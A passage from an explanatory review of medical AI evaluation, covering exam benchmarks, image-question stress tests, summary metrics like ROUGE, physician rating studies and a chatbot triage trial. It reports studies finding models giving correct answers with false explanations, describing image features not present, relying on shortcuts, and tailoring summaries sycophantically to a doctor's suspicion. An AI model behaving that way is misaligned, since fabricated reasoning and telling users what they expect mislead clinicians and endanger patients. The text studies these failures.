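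When models answered incorrectly, they tended to make the same mistakes as human candidates. In 63.7% of their wrong answers, the configurations chose the wrong option that was most popular with candidates. If they had picked among the wrong options at the same rates as candidates, the figure would have been 64.9%. The difference is not statistically clear.

Superficial cues in the questions don't clearly explain the models' success either. The team trained a simple program to pick answers from 11 surface features, such as an option's length and position, and words like "always". It did no better than choosing the longest option every time. The language models correctly answered 93.2% of the questions this program could solve and 91.7% of the rest. The solvable questions were also easier for people, and after the team adjusted for human difficulty, the models had no clear advantage on them.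 These results cover only the features the team measured.

The researchers also tried to find out whether the models had recalled facts or reasoned about patients, by having Claude Opus classify GPT-5.2's explanations for 238 correct answers. It labelled 59% as factual recall and 35% as clinical reasoning, but on the medicine exam it labelled 62% as reasoning. No clinician checked these labels, and an explanation written for a reader may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Still, the difference suggests that a combined score for the four professions mixes different kinds of question.

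### The same pattern in Germany

A much larger German study had already found the same thing as the Spanish one, so the evidence isn't limited to one year's exams. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,485 questions from 24 exams held between 2019 and 2024. The exams have two stages, which students take after their second and fifth years. The institute that sets them supplied the questions and the students' results. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 99.3% on the first stage and 98.4% on the second.

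On questions without images, the correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.32 for the first exam and 0.33 for the second. Cirkel and colleagues then picked out the 197 questions from the second exam that at most 30% of students had answered correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98% of them right. A second list contained 323 questions that at least two of the leading models had missed. Students averaged 63% on these, not far below their usual 75%. Only 40 questions appeared on both lists.

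The questions are confidential, so the team asked five language models to describe samples from each list without telling them how the lists were made. For the second exam, the models said the questions that only people found hard were mostly about recognising a specific pattern or recalling a particular test or standard drug. They said the questions that were hard only for models tended to be about choosing the right next step in a realistic situation, sometimes one involving legal or ethical issues.

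If this description is right, exam totals make models look better than they are, because models earn many of their points on recall and lose points on questions closer to a doctor's daily decisions. But the evidence is thin, because the questions were classified by models that had also been tested on the exam, not by humans. The prompt also didn't specify that the exam was German, so models may have lost some points only because they applied another country's rules.

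Memorized questions are less likely to explain the results here than on MedQA. Cirkel and colleagues cite a finding by Gallifant and colleagues that 99.2% of MedQA's test questions overlap with Dolma, an open collection of training text. A question counted as overlapping if it shared eight consecutive words with Dolma. Stock phrases from exam vignettes might meet that criterion, so the number of copied questions could be much lower. The German institute restricts access to its questions, although students may have seen versions of them on study websites.

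Three of the models had training data that ended between the spring and autumn exams of 2024. If their scores had depended on memorised questions, they should have done clearly worse in the autumn. They did slightly worse, but the differences were too small to rule out chance, and models with later training data also did worse on the second exam that autumn. Near-perfect scores on these exams therefore seem to reflect real knowledge of the material tested.

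### Why the exams can still work for people

The exams are still useful for ranking human candidates. In Spain's 2026 round, 34,553 candidates competed for 12,366 training places, and the average candidate got about 65% on the medicine exam. Candidates' scores are spread widely enough for the exam to rank them. It doesn't have to rank language models that answer nearly every question correctly.

Alaa and colleagues point out that exam boards have refined licensing exams over decades by observing how people perform, and that researchers have compared doctors' scores with later outcomes. In 2014, for example, Norcini and colleagues studied how licensing exam results related to the outcomes of patients treated by doctors trained abroad. But a relationship found among human doctors may not hold for language models.

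The link between exam scores and clinical ability probably depends on skills the exam never tests. A medical student who can name the treatment for Graves' disease has usually spent years on hospital wards, where she has learned to ask about symptoms that patients leave out. She can also examine a patient's neck for swelling. The exam doesn't need to cover these skills because nearly everyone who sits it has them, or because other parts of medical training check them. A model with the same score may lack them.

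Testing theorists call the missing condition measurement invariance, which means that a given score reflects the same level of ability in different groups. Suppose a student and a model both get 80%. If the student missed only the hardest questions, an examiner can reasonably trust him with simple cases. But the model may have missed some questions that most students find easy, in which case its score doesn't justify the same trust. García-Hidalgo and colleagues could not formally test for invariance because they had only totals for each question, not each candidate's answers. But their results and the German ones make invariance unsafe to assume.

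A score is still useful for narrower claims. A model that gets 99% on the German exams can answer almost any question that German examiners are likely to write in that format, but the score isn't enough evidence to call the model "better than a doctor".

### Changing the questions

Researchers can also examine a high score by altering the questions and checking whether the answers change as they should. Gu (2025) led a series of these stress tests on questions that combine text with a medical image. *Nature Medicine* published the work in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The figures below are from the 2025 version and cover questions from the journals JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The NEJM questions have five answer options.

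| Change to the questions | GPT-5, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image (JAMA) | 86.6% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 74.9% |
| Remove the image (NEJM) | 80.9% → 67.6% | 80.0% → 65.0% |
| Remove the image (NEJM questions chosen because they need it) | 66.3% → 37.7% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| Shuffle the options, with no image | 37.7% → 32.0% | 37.1% → 33.1% |
| Replace all four wrong options, with no image | 37.7% → 20.0% | 37.1% → 17.1% |
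| Replace all four wrong options, with the image | 66.3% → 90.9% | 67.4% → 92.6% |
| Swap the image for one that fits a wrong option | 83.3% → 51.7% | 80.8% → 47.5% |

GPT-5 lost fewer than four points on the JAMA questions when it couldn't see the images, so its score on them mostly measures how well it reads text. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu's team agreed that most of these questions could be answered without the image. Correct answers to them therefore don't show that a model can read medical images.

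On the NEJM questions that supposedly need the image, both models scored about 37% without it, while guessing would score 20%. Gu's team attributes this to shortcuts. Replacing the wrong options lowered accuracy to the level of guessing, even though the correct answer was still listed and a model that had memorised it could have picked it out. The models had probably been ruling out wrong options that didn't fit the patient's history, which stopped working when the new ones fitted better. A student without the image would try the same thing, and whether it counts as a fault depends on how doctors do on the same altered questions.

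The effect of shuffling is less certain. The percentages correspond to a set of 175 questions, so GPT-5's fall from 37.7% to 32.0% is a difference of ten answers. When the images were included, shuffling slightly raised both models' scores.

Swapping the image produced the most worrying result. The text and options stayed the same, but the new image supported a different option, so a model that relied on the image should have changed its answer. GPT-5 chose the newly correct option only about half the time. This may be partly because the text still described the original patient. If a history points to one disease and a scan to another, a careful doctor might hesitate too, and would probably ask whether someone had mixed up the files, which a multiple-choice question doesn't allow.

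Gu's team also read the models' reasoning and found correct answers with false explanations, including descriptions of features that weren't in the image. These errors don't affect the score, which depends only on the chosen letter. Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably help, and on the NEJM questions it lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini. Topol (2026), a co-author, summed up the findings as "Faulty reasoning, use of inappropriate shortcuts, hallucinations."

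The problem affects text questions as well as images. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a similar audit of questions from MedQA, in which other programs altered the questions to mislead models from 2024 and 2025. The models often got altered questions wrong after answering the originals correctly.

Models have improved since these tests, at least on unaltered exam questions with images. On the second German exam, Cirkel and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 94.4% of the questions with images correctly, compared with 98.9% of those without. The improvement is uneven. On the first exam, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on questions without images and 82.5% on those with them, while students' scores fell only from 71.2% to 64.3%. For most models, the gap was smaller on the second exam, and Cirkel and colleagues suspect that its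 image questions can partly be answered from the patient's history. They did not test this by rerunning the questions with the images removed.

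## What scores for clinical summaries measure

Unlike an exam question, a clinical summary has no single right answer. Two good doctors would describe the same hospital stay in different words and might choose different facts. Summarisation benchmarks score a model's summary on how closely it resembles a single summary written by a human. The score is therefore only as good as that comparison, and the human summary may contain information that was not in the model's input.

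### Source notes, reference summary and metric

The source notes are the documents the model reads, such as the nursing notes, scan reports and doctors' daily notes from one hospital stay. The reference summary is one a clinician wrote about the same patient, usually as part of ordinary work. The metric is a formula or program that scores the model's summary by comparing it with the reference. A benchmark averages these scores over hundreds or thousands of patients.

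*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies published up to June 2024. In 12 of them, the model had to write the "impression" of a radiology report, the short conclusion that follows the detailed findings. In another three, it had to write the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. Half of the 30 studies used MIMIC, the records from a single Boston hospital.

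Ten of the 30 studies relied on automatic metrics alone, and only one analysed the risks to patients. Just 16 stated who the summary was for, and it's hard to say what a good score would mean in the other 14.

### Counting shared words

The most familiar metrics belong to a family called ROUGE, which counts the words or phrases that two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words and gives three figures:

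- precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's summary
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines the other two, so a model can't get a high score just by writing a great deal or almost nothing.

Suppose a radiologist's impression of a chest X-ray is "no evidence of pneumonia", and a model writes "evidence of pneumonia". All three of the model's words are in the reference, so precision is 3/3 = 1. It includes three of the reference's four words, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 0.86. A second model writes "lungs are clear", which a doctor asking about pneumonia would probably accept. It shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0.

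| Model's summary | Precision | Recall | F1 | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evidence of pneumonia | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | No, it says the opposite |
| no evidence of pneumothorax | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | It is about a collapsed lung instead |
| no pneumonia | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Yes |
| lungs are clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | Acceptable |

Other versions of ROUGE also score the false summary highly. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words and gives it 0.80. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, and gives it 0.86 again. BLEU, an older metric from machine translation, is based mainly on precision and penalises texts shorter than the reference.

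An error can lower the score even less in a longer summary than in a four-word one. If a model copied a 200-word reference but left out one "no", its ROUGE-1 score would be 0.997.

BERTScore is meant to compare meanings. It uses BERT, an early language model, to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Each word in the model's summary is matched with the most similar word in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision. Recall is calculated the same way, starting from each word in the reference. "Lungs are clear" would now get some credit, because its words can partly match words that aren't identical. But every word in the false summary still has a close match, so it's likely to score well too.

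### How well metrics agree with clinicians

A metric with these faults could still be useful if clinicians usually prefer the summaries it scores higher. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of this in 196 studies that had run language models on real patient records. It found 35 automatic metrics, but only three studies that had compared any of them with human evaluation.

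The collected figures are rank correlations between the metrics' scores and clinicians' ratings. One study covered several kinds of clinical text, and another covered the impressions of PET reports, which describe scans made with a radioactive tracer.

| Metric | Completeness, clinical text | Correctness, clinical text | Conciseness, clinical text | Quality, PET impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
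| ROUGE-L | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| BLEU | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| BERTScore | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| BARTScore, adapted to PET reports | – | – | – | 0.57 |

In Du and colleagues' table, every metric's correlation with human evaluation is positive, and the highest is 0.57. They say in their abstract that no metric had a strong correlation, which is more accurate than the conclusion in their results that none of the metrics correlate with human evaluation. A correlation of 0.2 is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in the clinicians' ranking, but one of 0.57 accounts for about a third, which may be enough for some purposes. The correlations for PET impressions may be higher because the subject is narrower, and radiologists describing one kind of scan tend to use the same phrases.

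*Clinical Text Summarization*, a preprint of the study on several kinds of text, offers a reason why BLEU had the highest correlation with completeness. A longer summary has more words that could match the reference and avoids BLEU's penalty for short texts. This correlation may therefore reflect length as much as content. BERTScore and MEDCON, a metric that compares medical concepts, correlated best with correctness, but their lead over ROUGE-L was at most 0.02.

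Clinicians can also prefer the summaries that score lower on a metric. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, trained Llama 2, now several generations old, to write the notes that emergency doctors hand over when they admit a patient. The model's notes scored 0.322 on ROUGE-2, compared with 0.088 for the notes physicians had written at the time, and also scored higher on BERTScore. Three emergency physicians then read both notes for 50 patients and rated the physician-written notes higher on every quality, including correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and safety (4.50 against 4.06).

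The references probably explain this. The original notes varied too much in quality to train a model on, so an informatics specialist and three physicians spent 200 hours improving them. The model was trained on 1,500 of the improved notes, and the metrics compared its output with other notes from the same set. It had therefore been trained to write in the style of the references, which the emergency doctors had never seen. The three physicians who helped improve the references also rated the notes, and they still preferred their colleagues' notes to the model's.

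### Facts that were not in the notes

Reference summaries have a second problem, which particularly affects discharge summaries. A physician writes a discharge summary when a patient leaves hospital, for the doctor who will take over. It describes what happened and what should happen next, but the physician may have decided the next steps an hour earlier and recorded them nowhere else.

*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a physician's summary a model could have found in the notes. Its method, FairSumEval, uses a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, to break each summary into single facts, such as one diagnosis or one blood pressure reading. It then checks whether the notes support each fact and whether the other summary contains it. A fact counts as supported only if all its meaningful details are in the notes.

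They applied it to 200 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. The physicians' summaries contained 33,522 facts, about 168 per patient, and the notes supported 6,301 of them (18.8%). A model that accurately repeated every supported fact would miss about four-fifths of the facts in the physicians' summaries, and an ordinary metric would count the missing facts as the model's errors.

A statement in the physician's summary that the notes don't support may still be correct, because the physician may have spoken to the patient, looked at test results outside the notes or drawn a conclusion from several findings. The model's summary may also include a useful fact from the notes that the physician left out.

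Dua and colleagues therefore use two scores, one for supported facts and one for unsupported facts. Each is the number of facts the summaries share divided by the number in either:

overlap = M ÷ (R + G − M)

Here R is the number of facts of that kind in the reference summary, G is the number in the generated summary, and M is the number of matches. The count of matches can depend on which summary you start from, because a sentence in one may cover two facts in the other, so M is the average of the two counts.

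For Llama 3.3, one of the two models in the main experiment, the references had 6,301 supported facts and the model's summaries had 6,814. Llama's summaries covered 2,091 of the references' facts, and the references covered 3,240 of Llama's. M is about 2,666, and the overlap is 2,666 ÷ 10,449, or 0.26. The published figures are averages of the overlap for each patient. The percentages in the second and third rows below are calculated from the published counts.

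| | Llama 3.3 (general) | Med42 (medical) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's facts that the notes support | 65.4% | 63.5% |
| Supported reference facts that the model included | 33% | 43% |
| Unsupported reference facts that the model included | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Overlap on supported facts | 0.255 | 0.236 |
| Overlap on unsupported facts | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| Correlation between the two overlaps | 0.22 | 0.17 |
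| Correlation of ROUGE-L with supported overlap | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Correlation of ROUGE-L with unsupported overlap | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The correlations of 0.22 and 0.17 are weak, so a summary that agrees well with the physician on what was in the notes is not much more likely to agree on the rest. A single score that combines both kinds of agreement can't show which one improved. The correlation was also weak for a third model, Gemma 3 (0.23), but reached 0.40 for a fourth, MedGemma.

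ROUGE-L rose mainly with agreement on facts that weren't in the notes, so developers who use it to choose or tune a model could end up with one that guesses what physicians usually write. Summary length may explain part of this correlation. It was calculated across patients, and both ROUGE-L and the unsupported overlap could rise when a physician wrote a short summary, because there was less to miss.

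For a similar reason, the gap between the two overlap scores looks larger than it is. The references had 27,221 unsupported facts and Llama's summaries had only 3,603, so the overlap could not have exceeded about 0.13 even if each of Llama's had matched a different fact in the references. A fairer comparison is the share of Llama's facts that also appeared in the references, which was 48% for supported facts and 26% for unsupported ones.

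### How solid the 18.8% is

Both models in the main experiment are well behind current ones, but the 18.8% depends mostly on the physicians and the notes. A bigger limitation is that Dua and colleagues gave the model only written notes, without the hospital's tables of laboratory results or medication orders. Discharge summaries often repeat such information, and a hospital could easily supply it, so the supported share would probably be higher for a model with access to the whole record.

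The models could also read only about 5,650 tokens of notes (a token is a word or part of a word). The notes for 86 of the 200 patients were longer, so the team kept the earliest ones and cut the rest. Among the 114 patients whose notes fitted, the supported share was even lower, at 14.3%. The cut therefore can't be the main cause for those patients. But they had the least documentation, so their results don't show how much the cut affected the other 86.

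Errors by the language model that checked the facts could also matter. Five clinicians agreed with it on 19 of 20 decisions about support. In a larger check of 797 facts, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 89.9% of the "supported" labels and 86.0% of the "unsupported" ones. Most reference facts were labelled "unsupported", so even a small error rate for that label would affect many facts. If Claude was right wherever the two models disagreed, and the rates were the same for reference facts, the supported share would be about 28% instead of 19%, and a perfect summariser would still miss most of the reference.

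### A good summary depends on its reader

Which of the two models in this study is better also depends on what the summary is for. Med42 included more of the supported facts in the reference, but Llama had the higher overlap because it added less. Dua and colleagues had a language model compare the summaries blind. It judged that Med42 left out fewer supported facts for 98 patients and Llama for 48, and that Llama added less for 159 patients and Med42 for 21. It rated Med42 higher on overall clinical quality for 86 patients and Llama for 77, with 37 ties, which is no clear difference. A surgeon with two minutes before an operation might prefer Llama's summaries, while a family doctor taking over a complicated case might want the fuller ones.

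Medical researchers have long defined summarising by its use. In *Patient Information Summarization in Clinical Settings*, Keszthelyi, Gaudet-Blavignac and colleagues (2023) adopt a definition of it as collecting and condensing patient information to make a clinical task easier. But only 31 of the 128 papers they reviewed measured results in experiments with people, and only eight did so in real situations.

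Goodman, Yi and Morgan (2024), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*, argue that a summary can be accurate and still mislead. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* reports that the three had GPT-4 summarise a small set of anonymised documents. Given the same instructions and discharge documents, GPT-4 produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the patient's history. A summary's length, order and tone can all affect what a doctor concludes from it.

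The summaries also changed with what the doctor seemed to suspect. When the instructions for summarising a patient's earlier admissions mentioned a possible heart attack, the summary differed in clinically important ways from the one for possible pneumonia. Goodman and colleagues treat this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But a doctor would want some of this tailoring, since a patient's old heart scans matter more if the problem may be the heart. It becomes dangerous when the summary leaves out evidence against the doctor's suspicion, and a benchmark with one reference summary per patient can't distinguish useful tailoring from that kind of omission.

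In a well-known example, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a nonproductive cough, and the summary added "fever". The addition makes the symptoms look like a typical case of pneumonia and could lead a doctor to a diagnosis they wouldn't otherwise have made. If the reference were "chills and nonproductive cough" and a model put "fever" in front of it, the ROUGE-1 score would be 0.89.

Goodman and colleagues demonstrated these errors with one model, which is now long out of date. They didn't measure how often such errors occur or whether the errors change doctors' decisions. They called for clinical studies to find out, and for standards that cover more than accuracy.

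### Asking physicians to rate the summary

Rating forms for physicians are one way to take the reader into account. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents PDSQI-9, a form from a team led by researchers at the University of Wisconsin. Physicians rate whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and synthesised, meaning that it shows an understanding of the patient's condition. They also check its citations and look for stigmatising language. They judge the summary as one meant for a doctor who is about to see the patient for the first time and needs to know what other doctors have found.

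Seven physicians used it to make 779 ratings of 200 summaries of real patients' notes. The team reported three main reliability figures:

- An intraclass correlation of 0.867, which is the reliability of the average rating from several physicians.
- A Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575, which measures how far individual physicians agreed, after allowing for chance.
- A Cronbach's alpha of 0.879, which the team reported as evidence that the parts of the form measure the same thing.

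The first figure is for an average of five raters, so it overstates the form's reliability if a hospital plans to use only one. A standard formula puts the reliability of a single rater at about 0.57, close to Krippendorff's alpha. The third figure, Cronbach's alpha, may not be separate evidence, because it is identical to the intraclass correlation for seven of the eight qualities with published figures. This would happen if the calculation had compared raters instead of parts of the form.

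Raters agreed most on qualities that are easy to see. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.765 for citations and 0.663 for succinctness, but 0.394 for accuracy and 0.348 for usefulness. Alpha was low for accuracy partly because most summaries got high marks, which left little variation for raters to agree on. Hospitals care most about accuracy and usefulness, and would need several raters per summary to score them reliably.

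The form also distinguished good summaries from bad ones, but this was easier than telling two good models apart. The good summaries came from GPT-4o with careful instructions, and the bad ones came from smaller models that the team had told to make mistakes. The team did not test whether doctors make better decisions with summaries that score higher, so the evidence for PDSQI-9's reliability is stronger than the evidence for its criterion validity.

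### Testing whether a summary keeps what a task needs

*DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a summary still works as a source of information, rather than asking what a good summary looks like. The researchers had three language models summarise 64,734 notes from MIMIC-IV, containing the information available at admission, at three lengths. They then trained models to predict from either the full note or a summary whether the patient had heart failure. If a summary has kept what matters for that diagnosis, predictions from it should be about as good as those from the full note.

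The measure is AUROC, the chance that the program gives a patient with heart failure a higher risk than a patient without it.

| Text the program used | Average length | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 words | 0.939 |
| One-step summary | 262 words | 0.927 |
| Summary in four sections | 195 words | 0.921 |
| Short summary distilled from the sections | 87 words | 0.900 |

Oss Boll and colleagues describe the shortest summaries as about 20 times smaller than the notes, but their own word counts show that the summaries are about five times shorter. They say the best of these summaries kept 97% of the performance. Guessing already scores 0.5, so it makes more sense to measure from there. On average, the shortest summaries kept about 91% of the full notes' improvement over guessing. One model's score, Phi-4's, fell from 0.941 to 0.873.

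A language model acting as judge rated the shortest summaries highest for factual reliability, yet they were the worst for prediction. A shorter summary can contain fewer false statements because it says less. Two clinicians who compared summaries of 18 notes generally preferred the one-step version, and their preference did agree with the prediction results.

This kind of test is easy to repeat on thousands of summaries, and it scores them against something outside the text. But each test covers only one use of a summary. The notes listed patients' allergies, and a summary that left out a penicillin allergy would probably be just as useful for predicting heart failure. The notes also included each patient's medical history and medicines, so for many patients the program may only have needed to find an earlier mention of heart failure or a drug for it.

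In the human version of the test, doctors read the summary and answer questions about the patient. *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* reports such an experiment with an earlier kind of computer-generated summary. Clinicians answered 80% of the questions correctly with the summaries and 75% with the full records, a difference that could be due to chance. Equal accuracy would still be a good result for a summary that saves reading time.

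### Discharge summaries in two hospitals

Language models look better in studies where physicians read the summaries than the gaps in the metrics might suggest. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of the discharge summary for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Twenty-two physicians compared these with the physician-written originals without knowing which was which. They checked both versions for errors against the patient's notes, rather than using the physician's summary as the answer key.

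| | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The difference in overall quality was small enough to be due to chance, but the other differences were all statistically significant. A benchmark that recorded only overall quality would therefore have shown no clear difference between the model and the physicians, even though the model made 60% more errors. Most of the extra errors were omissions. The average potential for harm was low for both, but one of the model's summaries had the potential to cause permanent harm, while none of the physicians' did.

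The physicians' summaries contained about as many statements that FairSumEval labels unsupported as the model's did, 0.31 per summary against 0.23. Some of the physicians' unsupported statements were probably true, because a physician may have learned something on the last day that never reached the notes. Checking against the notes is fairer to the model than checking against the reference, but it can count a physician's true statements as errors.

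In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used invented primary care records, clinicians thought the AI summaries kept important information better than the clinician-written ones. They also noticed that one AI summary wrongly said a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the disease was getting worse. The patient had tolerated the first dose well, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether the disease was worse. The summary had the drug and the increase right, so the false reason would hardly change a score based on counting words.

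A Stanford team gave draft discharge summaries to doctors who were treating patients. *JAMA Network Open* published the results in May 2026, and Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the pilot. For ten weeks in 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received a summary for each of their patients every morning from MedAgentBrief, a system that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could ignore the drafts, but used some of the text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

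The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented statements in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm even without editing, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. That draft said a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, without mentioning that the treatment was complete and that the oral antibiotics were to prevent a different problem. Independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk. Nobody reported a draft that could cause severe harm.

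This is better evidence about a particular use than any similarity score, because the population, task and reader are all real. It's still an opinion about harm, since the study didn't track patient outcomes. Feedback was also voluntary. Physicians commented on 40% of the drafts they used and 7% of those they didn't, so the feedback largely leaves out drafts they found too poor to use. The study found no severe cases in 100 drafts, but even if those were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

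The benefits found in the pilot also depended on what researchers measured. Physicians thought they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a median saving of three minutes at most, which was not statistically significant. Their burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, though there was no comparison group. The Stanford researchers suggest that correcting a draft feels like less work than writing one.

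### Automatic metrics as a cheap first check

Human rating is too slow for much of the work of building a summariser. Junior physicians took a median of 11 minutes to read the notes and complete one PDSQI-9 form. At that rate, a developer would need about 1,800 hours of physicians' time to compare ten versions of a prompt on 1,000 patients, and the same again after the next change. A computer can calculate ROUGE for all 10,000 summaries within a few hours.

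Averaging also makes a noisy metric more useful. A metric that has a correlation of 0.2 with clinicians' ratings is a poor guide to the quality of one summary, but random errors cancel out over thousands of summaries, so a large drop in the average can indicate a real problem. This works only if the errors are random. Hartman and colleagues' model had an advantage on every note because it had learned the references' style, so adding more notes would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

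The San Francisco team compared each of the model's summaries with the physician's summary of the same patient and with one of a different patient chosen at random. ROUGE-L and BLEU were clearly higher for the right patient, though still low. These metrics could therefore help catch gross failures, such as an empty output or a summary of the wrong person's notes. They correlated poorly with the physicians' ratings, so they would be a bad way to choose between two competent models. Another metric, which compared the overall meaning of two texts, was high even when the two summaries described different patients.

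Newer automatic checks are more specific. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) had senior physicians choose three facts that a summary must include for each of 30 Stanford patients. Ten language models then voted on whether each fact was there. On this narrow task, the models were about as reliable as one physician. Their majority vote agreed with that of seven physicians at a kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.81, while a single physician averaged 0.67 against the other six. On summaries from a second system, the models' kappa was 0.75, 0.02 above the physicians' average on the same summaries.

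The check found large differences that a developer could act on. With GPT-4o, the share of key facts in the summary rose from 48% to 65% when the model worked through the notes in several steps instead of one. But the check can't detect the omission of any fact beyond the three listed for each patient. It also has the same problem as references, because the physicians chose the key facts from the original discharge summaries. One key fact was that a patient would return the following week to have a small skin cancer removed. If the physician arranged that on the last day, it may not have been in the notes. Confirming that each key fact appears in the notes before using it to score a model would solve this, and with three facts per patient it wouldn't take long.

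## From a model's correct answer to a person's decision

In the randomised trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, researchers measured how often people reach the right decision with a chatbot's help. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026. The 1,298 participants, chosen to match the UK's adult population, took part online (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). They read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man developing a severe headache after a night out or a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. They had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do, such as see a family doctor or go to an emergency department.

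The team randomly assigned participants to use a language model or, in the control group, any other method they liked. Most people in the control group used a search engine. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the scenarios covered ten conditions and the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. These models were among the best available in late 2024 and are now well out of date.

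When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right level of care 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition under 35% of the time and chose the right level of care about 44% of the time. Their decisions were no better than the control group's, and people who used search engines identified the condition more often, in over 40% of cases.

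The well-known gap of 61 percentage points between models and people is in naming the condition. People scored only about 12 points below the models on choosing the level of care, which matters more to a patient's immediate safety, but the models' advice was so often wrong that someone who followed it perfectly would still have made the wrong choice 44% of the time. A benchmark that scored only diagnoses would have missed this weakness in the models themselves.

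The participants were also acting out someone else's illness. A person with a real headache can notice things that a written scenario leaves out and may take a warning more seriously, so the trial can't show whether real patients would do better or worse.

### Dividing up the 61 points

Raman and colleagues applied their method of relaxing one assumption at a time to these results.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
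|---|---|---|---|
| Patients write the query instead of doctors | 95% | 83% | 12 |
| The exchange has several turns instead of one | 83% | 64% | 19 |
| The person gives the final answer instead of the model | 64% | 34% | 30 |

The wording of a description can greatly affect a model's advice. Science News reports that two participants described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal. A doctor would have asked whether the pain came on suddenly.

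The order of the steps affects how much of the drop each one appears to cause, because the changes affect one another. A conversation may lower accuracy much more when the person answering doesn't know which details matter than when they do. Suppose doctors had also held conversations of several turns with the models and accuracy had been 90%. Starting with that step, the extra turns would lower accuracy by 5 points (95 to 90) and patients' wording would lower it by 26 (90 to 64). The total drop would still be 31 points, but wording would now appear to cause most of it.

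Raman and colleagues' claim that this total of 31 doesn't depend on the order holds only if both changes come before the person's decision. Researchers could have started with the decision instead, by showing people the model's answer to the full scenario and asking them to name the condition. If 70% had then named the right one, the decision would account for 25 points and the changes to the conversation for 36. So the finding that about half the gap comes from outcome assumptions, which conversation data can't test, also depends on the order.

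In their plain-language article, Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30 points, which remained after the other two steps, to whether patients follow the model's advice. Some participants ignored correct diagnoses, but Bean and colleagues also found that the models often mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that the models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but the final decision didn't include it.

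Suppose a chatbot suggests migraine, tension headache and a bleed around the brain, and the user settles on migraine. The user has followed the chatbot, so a reminder to take its advice would not help, but a clearer answer might. Scoring could also explain part of the drop, if a model got credit for a list of conditions while a person wrote down only one. So we can't attribute the whole 30-point drop to patients' behaviour.

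Doctors also fail to use some of a model's correct answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% with a model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so access to the model gave physicians about an eighth of the improvement its own score would suggest.

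### A tool that health workers liked

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied real patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The study's 21 community health workers have a three-year diploma and often work where there is no doctor. In each of 660 visits, a health worker saw the patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a model's comments.

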